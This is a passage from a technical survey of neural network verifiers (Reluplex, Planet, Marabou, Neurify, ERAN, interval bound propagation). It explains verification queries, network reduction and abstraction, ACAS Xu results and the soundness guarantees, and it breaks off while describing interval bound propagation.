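# Neural network verifiers on original and reduced networks: Reluplex, Planet, Marabou, Neurify, ERAN and interval bound propagation

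## What the verifiers are asked and what it means to reduce a network

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because the region usually contains infinitely many points. For example, ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, had been through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that this did not rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points in the neural networks proposed for the system.

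Proofs of this kind can take a long time. Katz and colleagues' verifier took about 50 hours on one property of one ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons, and many networks in use are hundreds of times larger. Researchers therefore often shrink the network and verify the smaller one. The usefulness of this approach depends on how much time it saves and whether anything about the large network can be inferred from an answer about the small one.

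### Networks, queries and answers

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If Vᵢ stands for the values in layer i, Wᵢ for the weights leading into it and Bᵢ for its biases, then

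Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

for every hidden layer. The output layer follows the same rule without the ReLU.

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write it as ⟨N, P, Q⟩. The verifier has to determine whether any input x₀ satisfies P while the output N(x₀) satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes a violation of the desired property, so the property holds if the answer is UNSAT, meaning that no such input exists. SAT means that such an input exists, and it is a counterexample.

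P is usually a list of linear inequalities, and Q often has the form y > c for a single output y. More complicated conditions can be put in this form by adding a few neurons to the end of the network. For example, to check whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, Elboher and colleagues add t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), then check whether t₁ + t₂ > 0.

One collision-avoidance property from Katz and colleagues covers an intruder that is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The network scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The property requires y, the score for "clear of conflict", to be at most 1,500. P consists of the three inequalities on distance and speed, and Q is the negated requirement, y > 1500. Their verifier returned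 UNSAT for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and timed out on the other four. It returned SAT for a different property, about which advisory should follow "weak left". The counterexample was an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

For image classifiers, the property to verify is usually local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) consider all images in which every pixel is within ε of its value in a given image, such as a handwritten nine. For digits they use ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Here P is an interval for each pixel, and Q is the condition that some other digit scores higher than nine, which gives one query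 for each of the nine wrong digits. If the network outputs a steering angle instead of a class, the property requires the angle to stay within a set range.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer; an incomplete verifier may stop with "unknown". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives equivalent definitions in terms of proofs, in which a sound method proves only true statements and a complete method can prove all of them. An algorithm can have these properties even if the program that runs it does not. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but acknowledged that their implementation does not guarantee soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers.

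### Why size matters

The activation function makes these queries hard. Without it, the network collapses into a linear map plus a constant, and each query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out. A ReLU neuron is in one of two phases. It is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the query is again a linear program. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

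Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds a solution quickly in every case. To show this, they translated logical formulas into networks. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1, so one ReLU neuron can represent "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". A fast verifier for all such networks could therefore also quickly determine whether a formula can be made true, which is a well-known hard problem in logic.

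Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. The original proof did not show that a counterexample can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits, and its treatment of inputs close to 0 or 1 was not rigorous. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallower does not by itself make the problem easy. The theoretical case for removing neurons is that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, no matter how many inputs the network has.

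2ⁿ is an upper bound, and in practice there are often far fewer phase combinations to check. A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input region. A stable neuron has only one possible phase and adds no cases, whereas each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) observe in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that in most networks only a small share of the ReLU neurons are unstable for a given region. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the phases of about 10% of the neurons determined the phases of all the others. The number of unstable neurons is thus a better guide to difficulty than the total number of neurons. A reduction that removes only stable neurons makes each linear program smaller but does not change the number of phase combinations.

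Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the worst cases do not disappear when the weights change a little. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after small random changes to every weight and bias. The theorem concerns worst-case starting networks and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

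### The six verifiers

Reluplex, Planet and Marabou are exact solvers, meaning their algorithms are sound and complete for the ReLU networks considered here. Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex. Planet comes from Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since changed a great deal (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). Neurify, by Wang and colleagues, combines bounds on the network's output with a search that splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. ERAN is a toolset of several methods, the best known of which is DeepPoly. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method included in several tools, among them Marabou 2.0. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

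### Four relations between a reduced network and the original

A reduced network is any smaller network made from the original, and an answer about it can be very useful or of little use. Let N be the original network and R the reduced one, and suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds c.

R may be an over-approximation of N, meaning that R(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. Elboher and colleagues build such networks by merging neurons. If R never exceeds c, neither does N, so an UNSAT result for R also holds for N, but a SAT result may not. In their example, N outputs 3 on some input and R outputs 5. Both outputs are within a limit of 10, but when the limit is 4, the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, which violates the property on R but not on N. The usual remedy is refinement, which undoes part of the reduction before the verifier runs again. This loop is called counterexample-guided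 abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

Exact equivalence on an input region is a stronger relation, requiring R(x) = N(x) for every x that satisfies P. The two networks may differ elsewhere, but both UNSAT and SAT results for R also hold for N. Stable neurons make such a reduction possible. A neuron that is inactive throughout the region always outputs zero there and can be removed. One that is always active is linear there and can be merged into the next layer. Marabou 2.0 similarly computes bounds before its search and removes from the query any ReLUs that have become linear.

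With a bounded difference, the outputs of R and N differ by at most a known ε for every input in the region. A proof that R stays at or below c − ε then shows that N stays at or below c, and an input on which R exceeds c + ε is also a counterexample for N. If the largest output of R falls between those two values, the result is inconclusive. Soltanalian derives a bound of this type for two networks with the same connections but different weights, by multiplying the change in each weight by the most that weight can affect the output and adding up the products. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the same idea to replace a ReLU network with one that has a different activation function. Both use it to prove results about complexity rather than to make a network smaller.

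The last possibility is to train a replacement network, with no guarantee that it behaves like the original. Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, present a tool, R4V, that removes or shrinks layers and then trains the new network to imitate the old one. They measure how closely the two agree on a set of data, but the networks may differ by any amount on other inputs, so a proof about the replacement does not carry over to the original. The proof is still useful if the replacement is the network used in the car or drone, as Shriver and colleagues intend.

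An abstract network is a reduced network with a proved relation to the original that lets at least some answers carry over. A retrained replacement does not qualify because it has no such proved relation.

### Two meanings of "abstraction"

The literature also uses "abstraction" for methods that simplify the activation functions inside a verifier while the network stays the same size. *A review of abstraction methods towards verifying neural networks*, by Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, distinguishes these from methods that reduce the size of the model.

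Planet's treatment of ReLU neurons is a clear example of the first kind. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Ehlers replaces the exact rule for the output d with three linear conditions: d ≥ 0, d ≥ z and d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). On a graph, these enclose a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve and many points off it. The verifier can then analyze the neuron without choosing a phase. This approximation removes no neurons, but it allows some values that the network never produces. IBP and DeepPoly also approximate the computation in this sense, each with a different shape.

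The two kinds of abstraction are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. For example, Neurify's approximation can produce a false counterexample. Neurify detects this by running the network on the counterexample, then refines the approximation to remove it. This resembles CEGAR, but the original network stays unchanged throughout. Many experiments use both kinds of abstraction, when a researcher builds an abstract network and passes it to a verifier that approximates. An inconclusive result may then come from either the abstract network or the verifier's approximation.

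### The recurring test networks

Most of the experiments use a small group of networks.

| Network | Input | Size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | 5 numbers: a distance, two angles, two speeds | 300 hidden neurons each, in 6 layers | scores for 5 advisories |
| MNIST classifiers | grey image of a handwritten digit, 784 pixels | 48 to 4,804 ReLUs in Wang and colleagues' tests | scores for 10 digits |
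| CIFAR-10 classifiers | small colour photograph, 3,072 values | about 8,300 to 230,000 hidden neurons in Gowal and colleagues' tests | scores for 10 kinds of object |
| DAVE-2 | colour road image, 100 × 100 pixels | 82,669 neurons | steering angle for a car |
| DroNet | grey image, 200 × 200 pixels | more than 475,000 neurons | steering angle and probability of collision for a drone |

The designers of ACAS Xu trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB and were meant to replace a table of more than 2 GB. Each has only five inputs, which suits methods that split the input region into smaller pieces. Wang and colleagues found that this approach quickly becomes less efficient as the number of inputs grows, so a good result on ACAS Xu may not extend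 to images.

The sizes for DAVE-2 and DroNet come from Shriver and colleagues' study. Other studies use smaller networks modelled on DAVE-2, such as the one Wang and colleagues tested, which has 10,276 ReLUs. The property Wang and colleagues checked also allows the steering angle to deviate by up to 30 degrees, compared with 10 in Shriver and colleagues' study, so their results for the two driving networks are not directly comparable.

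### A running example

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

To check whether y can exceed 0.25, we let P be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q be y > 0.25. The two hidden neurons always have the same value, so y is always 0 and the correct answer is UNSAT. Neither neuron is stable, because x can be negative or positive.

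## How Reluplex, Planet and Marabou reach exact answers

Reluplex, Planet and Marabou all search through the phases of a network's ReLUs and use linear programming to rule out many combinations at once. They differ in when they fix a ReLU's phase and in how much of the search they can skip after a failed attempt.

### Reluplex repairs ReLUs before it splits them

Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs. It uses only the part of simplex that searches for values satisfying a set of linear constraints. The method stores the constraints as a table of equations, called the tableau, with a lower limit, an upper limit and a current value for each variable. For example, to express y = f₁ + f₂, it introduces an error variable a = y − f₁ − f₂ and sets both limits of a to 0.

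The current values always satisfy the tableau's equations, but some may lie outside their limits. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, and the algorithm cannot change that variable directly. It must first swap the variable with one from the right-hand side (a pivot) and then change its value (an update). This may push other variables outside their limits, which the algorithm then corrects. If a variable is outside its limits and no variable on the right-hand side of its equation has room to move in the direction needed to correct it, no solution exists and the result is UNSAT.

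ReLUs do not fit in the tableau because they are not linear. Katz and colleagues give each ReLU neuron two variables, b for its weighted input sum and f for its output. The tableau connects b to the previous layer and f to the next layer. A separate list records that each pair should satisfy f = max(0, b). The algorithm lets pairs break this rule temporarily, as simplex lets variables go outside their limits.

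The worked example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, where b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. This puts y below its lower limit, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. The error variable for y = f₁ + f₂ is now 0.5 instead of 0. A pivot and an update bring it back to 0 by raising f₁ to 0.5.
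3. All limits hold, but f₁ is 0.5 while b₁ is 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. The algorithm repairs the pair by raising b₁ to 0.5.
4. The equation b₁ = x is now off by 0.5, and another pivot and update raise x to 0.5.
5. The equation b₂ = −x is off as well, and the same kind of step lowers b₂ to −0.5. Since f₂ is still 0, which equals max(0, −0.5), every constraint holds. The result is SAT, with x = 0.5 as the input.

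The algorithm never had to choose a phase here. In other cases, repairing one pair can repeatedly break another, as in the running example from the previous section. There b₁ and b₂ both equal x, y = f₁ − f₂, and the query is whether y can be 0.25 or more. (Simplex lets a variable equal its limit, so ≥ replaces >.) Raising y to 0.25 raises f₁ to 0.25, and repairing the first pair raises x to 0.25. Now b₂ is 0.25 too, so repairing the second pair raises f₂ to 0.25. But then f₁ has to rise to 0.5 to keep y at 0.25, which breaks the first pair again. The values rise in steps of 0.25 until x reaches its limit of 1.

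Katz and colleagues therefore count the repairs to each pair and split the query in two when the count reaches five, a number they chose by experiment. One branch requires b₁ ≥ 0, so f₁ = b₁, and the other requires b₁ ≤ 0, so f₁ = 0. In the first branch x cannot be negative, so the second neuron is active too and y = x − x = 0. In the second branch y = −f₂, which is never positive. Since y cannot reach 0.25 in either branch, the answer is UNSAT after one split.

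Many ReLUs never need a split because the algorithm also tightens the limits on variables while it runs. For example, if x = y + z and both y and z are at least 1, then x is at least 2. If such a deduction shows that a ReLU's input b is always positive, the ReLU is always active and the algorithm doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues tighten the limits of one variable after every pivot and the limits across the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

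Sometimes a derived lower limit is higher than the upper limit, which means that the current combination of phases is impossible. The contradiction may come from an early split. If eight splits are active and the fifth caused the contradiction, the algorithm can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth without trying their other branches.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, each testing whether one output of an ACAS Xu network can reach a given value. Four were satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a field such as linear arithmetic. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the SMT solvers solved nothing and the other two solved two queries each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three in about a second each and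 timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The answer to every query was SAT, meaning that a suitable input exists, so the comparison does not measure how fast the tools prove that none exists.

The second test is more informative because most of its properties hold and need a proof.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
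| 1: distant, slow intruder; score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2: same situation; "clear of conflict" never the worst option | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| 3: intruder straight ahead and approaching; never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4: slower intruder straight ahead and moving away; never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
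| 5: near intruder from the left; "strong right" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6: intruder far enough away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7: large vertical separation; never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8: large vertical separation after "weak left"; "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9: nearby intruder after "weak right"; "strong left" | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours | 227,002 |
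| 10: far-away intruder; "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

All 45 networks are the same size, but the times differ greatly. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, and property 1 took about 2.7 hours per solved network. Property 4 covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, while property 1 covers every intruder beyond a certain distance, from any direction. In property 7, the one with no answer, the distance and both angles can take any value in their full range.

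The robustness tests show more directly how the input region affects proof time, because the network and the central input stay the same. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds when each input value could vary by 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A tenfold increase in the allowed change made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. Comparisons of an original and a reduced network therefore need to use the same input regions, or differences between the regions may hide the effect of the reduction.

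Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per solved network for property 1, far below the theoretical limit. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs by placing two copies of a network side by side and checking whether similar inputs can give very different outputs. This method doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer limits the search to a small input region, and it worked only on small networks.

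### Planet approximates the whole network, then searches

Planet replaces every unstable ReLU with the triangle described in the previous section. This produces a single linear program whose solutions include every behavior of the network, plus some that the network cannot produce. If none of these solutions violates the property, the answer is UNSAT and no search is necessary.

In the running example, the input of each hidden neuron lies between −1 and 1, so its triangle requires h ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0, h₁ and h₂ may each take any value from 0 to 0.5. The linear program therefore allows h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, which gives y = 0.5. The two neurons always have equal values in the network, but the relaxation does not require this, so it cannot rule out y > 0.25.

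Fixing the phases restores this fact. If both neurons are active, both equal x and y = 0. If both are inactive, both equal 0 and y = 0. In the two combinations where one is active and the other inactive, x must be at least 0 and at most 0, so x, both neurons and y are all 0. None of the four combinations allows a violation, so the answer is UNSAT.

A narrower triangle lets fewer impossible values through, so Ehlers tightens the limits on each neuron's input. Planet first computes rough limits by interval arithmetic. It then solves two linear programs per neuron, to find its smallest and largest possible values, and rebuilds the triangles with the new limits. These programs include the violation that Planet is looking for as a constraint. In the running example, adding y ≥ 0.25 confines x to [−0.5, 0.5]. The new triangles allow y to be at most 0.25, and only at x = 0, so another round would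 leave no solution. With a violation of y ≥ 0.01, however, each round would take only 0.02 off each end of the range, and Planet would need about 50 rounds. Planet stops tightening when the limits change little between rounds, and then begins its search.

Planet also accepts MaxPool nodes, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. For two inputs c₁ and c₂ with lower limits l₁ and l₂, and an output d, the relaxation is d ≥ c₁, d ≥ c₂ and d ≤ c₁ + c₂ − min(l₁, l₂). A MaxPool node has one phase per input, in which that input is the largest.

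A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, controls the search. Its variables stand for statements such as "neuron 12 is active", and its starting formula requires every neuron to have exactly one phase. The search repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver sets a phase for some neuron.
2. Planet passes the resulting limits through the network to find phases that now follow. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving a linear program.
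3. Planet solves the linear program with exact equations for the neurons whose phase is set and triangles for the others.
4. If the program has no solution, Planet adds a conflict clause, a formula that forbids the combination of phases responsible. If it has a solution and every phase is set, the answer is SAT, because no approximation remains. Otherwise the search continues.

For an inactive neuron with input z and output d, the exact conditions are d = 0 and z ≤ 0. For an active neuron Planet needs d ≤ z, which together with the triangle's d ≥ z gives d = z. (Ehlers's paper prints d ≥ z at this point, which would add nothing to the triangle.)

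Short conflict clauses rule out much more of the search than long ones. If 30 neurons have fixed phases and the linear program has no solution, a clause that forbids that exact combination rules out only a small part of the search. If the phases of four of those neurons are enough to cause the contradiction, a clause about those four rules out every combination that contains them. Planet looks for such a group by elastic filtering. It adds a slack variable to each phase condition, which allows the condition to be violated, and minimizes the total slack. The neuron with the largest slack contributed most to the conflict, so Planet makes its condition strict again. It repeats this until the program has no solution, then builds the clause from only the neurons with strict conditions.

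When a linear program does have a solution, Planet finds the one with the smallest total output from the neurons whose phase is open. If that total is positive, at least one of these neurons must be active, and Planet adds this condition to the formula.

Ehlers tested Planet on two kinds of network. The first predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and has 40 linear nodes, a MaxPool layer, 19 ReLUs and two outputs. For each of 100 traffic situations, Ehlers searched for the widest margin within which the prediction stays the same, producing 500 queries in total. Gurobi and Yices, an SMT solver, were too slow for practical use on these queries. When Ehlers added Planet's linear approximation to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases, while Yices was still slower. The approximation therefore appears to account for much of Planet's advantage.

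The second network recognizes MNIST digits and has 1,341 nodes. Ehlers asked for an image that the network scores as a 2 by a margin of at least δ over every other digit. Planet found one in about 4 minutes for δ = 20 and in about 33 minutes for δ = 30. For δ = 35 it ran for four hours without an answer, and for δ = 50 it proved in under 5 minutes that no such image exists. Such queries are hardest near the point where the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. Planet also proved in under 2 minutes that changes of up to 8% in pixel brightness could not make the network classify a certain 3 as a 4, but it timed out at 12%.

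### What Marabou kept and what it replaced

The first version of Marabou, released in 2019, kept the main loop of Reluplex, which repairs violated limits, then violated activation functions, and splits the problem into cases after too many repairs. Marabou had its own simplex engine, while Reluplex used a modified version of the open-source package GLPK. Marabou also added support for the Max function and a way to compute limits from the structure of the whole network. Its divide-and-conquer mode ran a query for a short time and, if it found no answer, cut the input region into pieces and gave each piece more time. In its developers' first tests, with four processor cores, Marabou was generally faster than Planet but usually not faster than ReluVal, which relies heavily on network-wide limits.

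By default, Marabou 2.0 replaces the earlier repair procedure with DeepSoI (SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities"). Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair may break another. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLUs are from obeying their rule and tries to reduce the total to 0, making some random choices as it does so. A total of 0 means that it has found a real counterexample. If the total does not reach 0, Marabou splits on the neuron with the greatest effect on it. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the older procedure.

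Marabou 2.0 also computes network-wide limits every time the search reaches a new combination of phases, and it offers seven methods for this. The default is DeepPoly, which the next section explains. Marabou now also sets up extra variables at the start so that a later split only changes limits and adds no equations to the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

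Users who have Gurobi can hand over the whole search to it. Marabou first tightens the limits and then writes the query as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Katz and colleagues used a standard encoding of this kind in their own tests of Gurobi. For a ReLU with input z and output d, it adds a variable p that is 1 for the active phase and 0 for the inactive phase, a very large constant M, and the conditions

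−M(1 − p) ≤ z − d ≤ M(1 − p), 0 ≤ d ≤ Mp, z ≤ Mp.

If p = 1, the first condition forces d = z. If p = 0, the others force d = 0 and z ≤ 0. Marabou offers this mode because Gurobi is faster on some queries and Marabou's own search on others.

Marabou 2.0 can use several processors in two ways. In the first, it divides the query into independent parts. It splits the input region if the network has ten inputs or fewer, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and otherwise splits on activation functions, as it does for networks that take images. In the second, every processor works on the same query with different random choices, and Marabou uses the first answer found.

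Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and a limit of one hour per query. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median memory use was 57 MB, down from 604 MB. Version 2.0 was slower on some queries. On one robot navigation query, the early version found a counterexample in 0.2 seconds and version 2.0 took 25.5 seconds. The navigation queries on which version 2.0 was clearly slower all have the answer SAT, where a lucky first guess can end the search.

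These figures matter for older studies of reduced networks. Elboher and colleagues published theirs in 2019, so they used an early version of Marabou. Version 2.0 might be able to handle queries on the original network that were too slow with the early version, in which case reducing the network could help less.

Development has continued since 2024. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (March 2026) extends Marabou to reuse conflicts from one query in a later, more restricted one. These resemble Planet's conflict clauses, but they outlast the query that produced them. The tests include searches for the largest distance at which a network is still robust. A CEGAR loop also produces a series of related queries, but it is a different case because it changes the network between them. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a step to Marabou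 that tries out phases in advance to derive new constraints, and still cites Wu and colleagues' paper for the description of the tool. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks on the 2017 Reluplex algorithm.

### Which networks and properties each tool accepts

| Tool | Activations and layers | Conditions | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | ReLU; fully connected layers | linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | prototype for the ACAS Xu networks |
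| Planet, 2017 | ReLU, MaxPool and linear nodes, including convolutional layers | linear inequalities, which may combine inputs and outputs | its own format, with a converter for networks from the Caffe software |
| Marabou, 2019 | ReLU and Max; fully connected and convolutional layers | linear inequalities on inputs and outputs | .nnet and TensorFlow networks; properties as text or in Python |
| Marabou 2.0, 2024 | eight piecewise-linear types, four others; also residual connections and graph networks | linear inequalities on any neurons, and "or" conditions | ONNX, .nnet and TensorFlow networks; properties in VNN-LIB, Marabou's own text format or Python |

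A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. Ehlers points out that a verifier can treat it as ordinary linear nodes that share weights, so the layer needs no special algorithm. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists residual connections, which let a value skip some layers, among the structures Marabou supports.

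Planet's input conditions can relate pixels to one another as well as set a separate interval for each. In one test, Ehlers required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 0.05, which allows a smooth stain but not isolated specks. Planet took about 9 minutes to prove that no such stain makes the network classify the 3 as a 4. A method that accepts only intervals would have to ignore this condition and check a larger region.

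The eight piecewise-linear types in Marabou 2.0 are ReLU, leaky ReLU, Max, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping to a range, and general "or" conditions. Marabou's search can split each of these into linear cases. The other four types are sigmoid, tanh, softmax and the product of two variables, which have no linear pieces. For sigmoid and tanh, Marabou encloses the curve between straight lines and adds more lines where a spurious counterexample appears. Wu and colleagues also call this mode CEGAR, although the network stays the same size. Marabou can only approximate softmax and products.

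Marabou's main input format is now ONNX, a common exchange format for networks. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, demonstrates the tool with an ONNX file and a property file in VNN-LIB, a shared text format. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced support for queries about several networks at once and about hidden layers. Users could potentially write such a query to check whether a reduced network and its original give similar outputs.

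Running several tools on one network is tedious because their file formats differ. DNNV, a common front end, reduces this work. Its *Deep Neural Network Verification* page lists a command that installs Reluplex, Planet, Marabou and six other verifiers.

### Properties that involve several outputs

Whether a property needs extra neurons depends on how its violation combines the outputs. Property 3 in the table of ACAS Xu results requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. It is violated when that score is at most each of the other four scores. The network stays unchanged because these four linear inequalities, which must all hold, are already a valid output condition.

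"Or" conditions are harder. Property 8 requires either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. A violation means that at least one of the other three advisories scores below both. Let w and c be the scores of the two permitted advisories and y₁, y₂ and y₃ the scores of the others. One neuron computes the smaller of w and c:

m = w − ReLU(w − c).

Three more neurons compare it with the other scores:

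tᵢ = ReLU(m − yᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3.

Each tᵢ is positive exactly when advisory i scores below both permitted ones. The new output t = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ is therefore positive exactly when the property fails, and the output condition becomes t > 0. Ehlers notes that the same approach works for any combination of "and" and "or".

In a tool that requires strict layers, the scores yᵢ also have to pass through the layer that computes m. A ReLU would turn negative scores into 0, so each score needs two neurons, y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). Planet does not need the paired neurons, because it supports linear nodes and networks without strict layers.

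The alternative is to split the property into several queries. Property 8 becomes three, one for each advisory that might score below both permitted ones, and it holds if all three are UNSAT. This adds no ReLUs but repeats much of the work. Reduction methods that build an over-approximation often need the single-output form, because they require the reduced network's output to be never lower than the original's, which compares one number with another. The neurons added to produce that single output are then part of the network being reduced.

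### What the theorems guarantee

Katz and colleagues' soundness proof follows the steps of the algorithm. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions. Tightening a limit never excludes a solution, and every value of b falls into at least one branch of a split. Therefore, if all branches end in a contradiction, the original problem had no solution.

The completeness proof for Reluplex uses a simple strategy that always finishes: split every ReLU first, then run simplex on each resulting case. With 300 ReLUs this could mean 2³⁰⁰ runs, so the proof shows only that the search ends eventually. The practical strategy also ends, because it allows each ReLU pair only a fixed number of repairs before a split. Ehlers states no separate theorem for Planet, but a similar argument applies because there are finitely many phase combinations and the linear program is exact once every phase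 is set. Marabou's guarantee covers piecewise-linear functions but not sigmoid, tanh, softmax or products.

Completeness does not limit the running time. Reluplex would in theory reach a definite answer on Property 7, but the experiment ended without one. Comparisons of original and reduced networks therefore usually count the queries a tool solves within a time limit, and a complete tool can score badly on that measure.

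The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which the programs do not use. Exact fractions would make Reluplex at least ten times slower, according to Katz and colleagues. Their program instead measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots and recomputes the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Most of their experiments needed at most two recomputations. Planet treats one value as larger than another only if they differ by at least 0.0001. Ehlers found no disagreement between its answers and those of Yices, which calculates exactly. These precautions make wrong answers less likely but do not rule them out.

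Rounding errors are a smaller problem for SAT than for UNSAT, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer comes without such a test. Marabou 2.0 can therefore produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program can check without repeating the search. The certificate follows the tree of splits and, for each final branch, lists multipliers that combine the equations into one that contradicts the limits. In the running example, the tree has two branches, and in the branch with both neurons active the combined equation is y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25.

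Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million final branches. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the branches, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest. In 2024 a checker with exact arithmetic and a formal proof of correctness was still in development. Marabou 2.0 cannot produce certificates for rounding, clipping or smooth functions. According to Isac, as of July 2026 it also cannot produce them when it divides a query among several processors.

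## How interval bound propagation, ERAN and Neurify compute bounds

Planet and Marabou compute bounds on the values of a network's neurons to shorten their search. IBP and the methods in ERAN use only such bounds. They calculate a range that contains every output the network can produce for the given inputs. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because the range may contain values that the network never produces. Neurify begins the same way but can continue with a search.

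The methods differ mainly in what they record about each neuron. IBP keeps a numerical lower and upper bound, DeepPoly adds two linear formulas in terms of earlier neurons, and Neurify keeps two linear formulas in terms of the network's inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues describe each neuron's interval by its centre μ and its radius r, so that the neuron's value lies between μ − r and μ + r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres and radii are

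μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3c + 1 and both a and c lie between 0 and 1. Their centres and radii are all 0.5. The new centre is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the new radius is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the neuron lies between −2 and 3. A negative weight swaps the ends of an interval, and the absolute values keep the radius from becoming negative.

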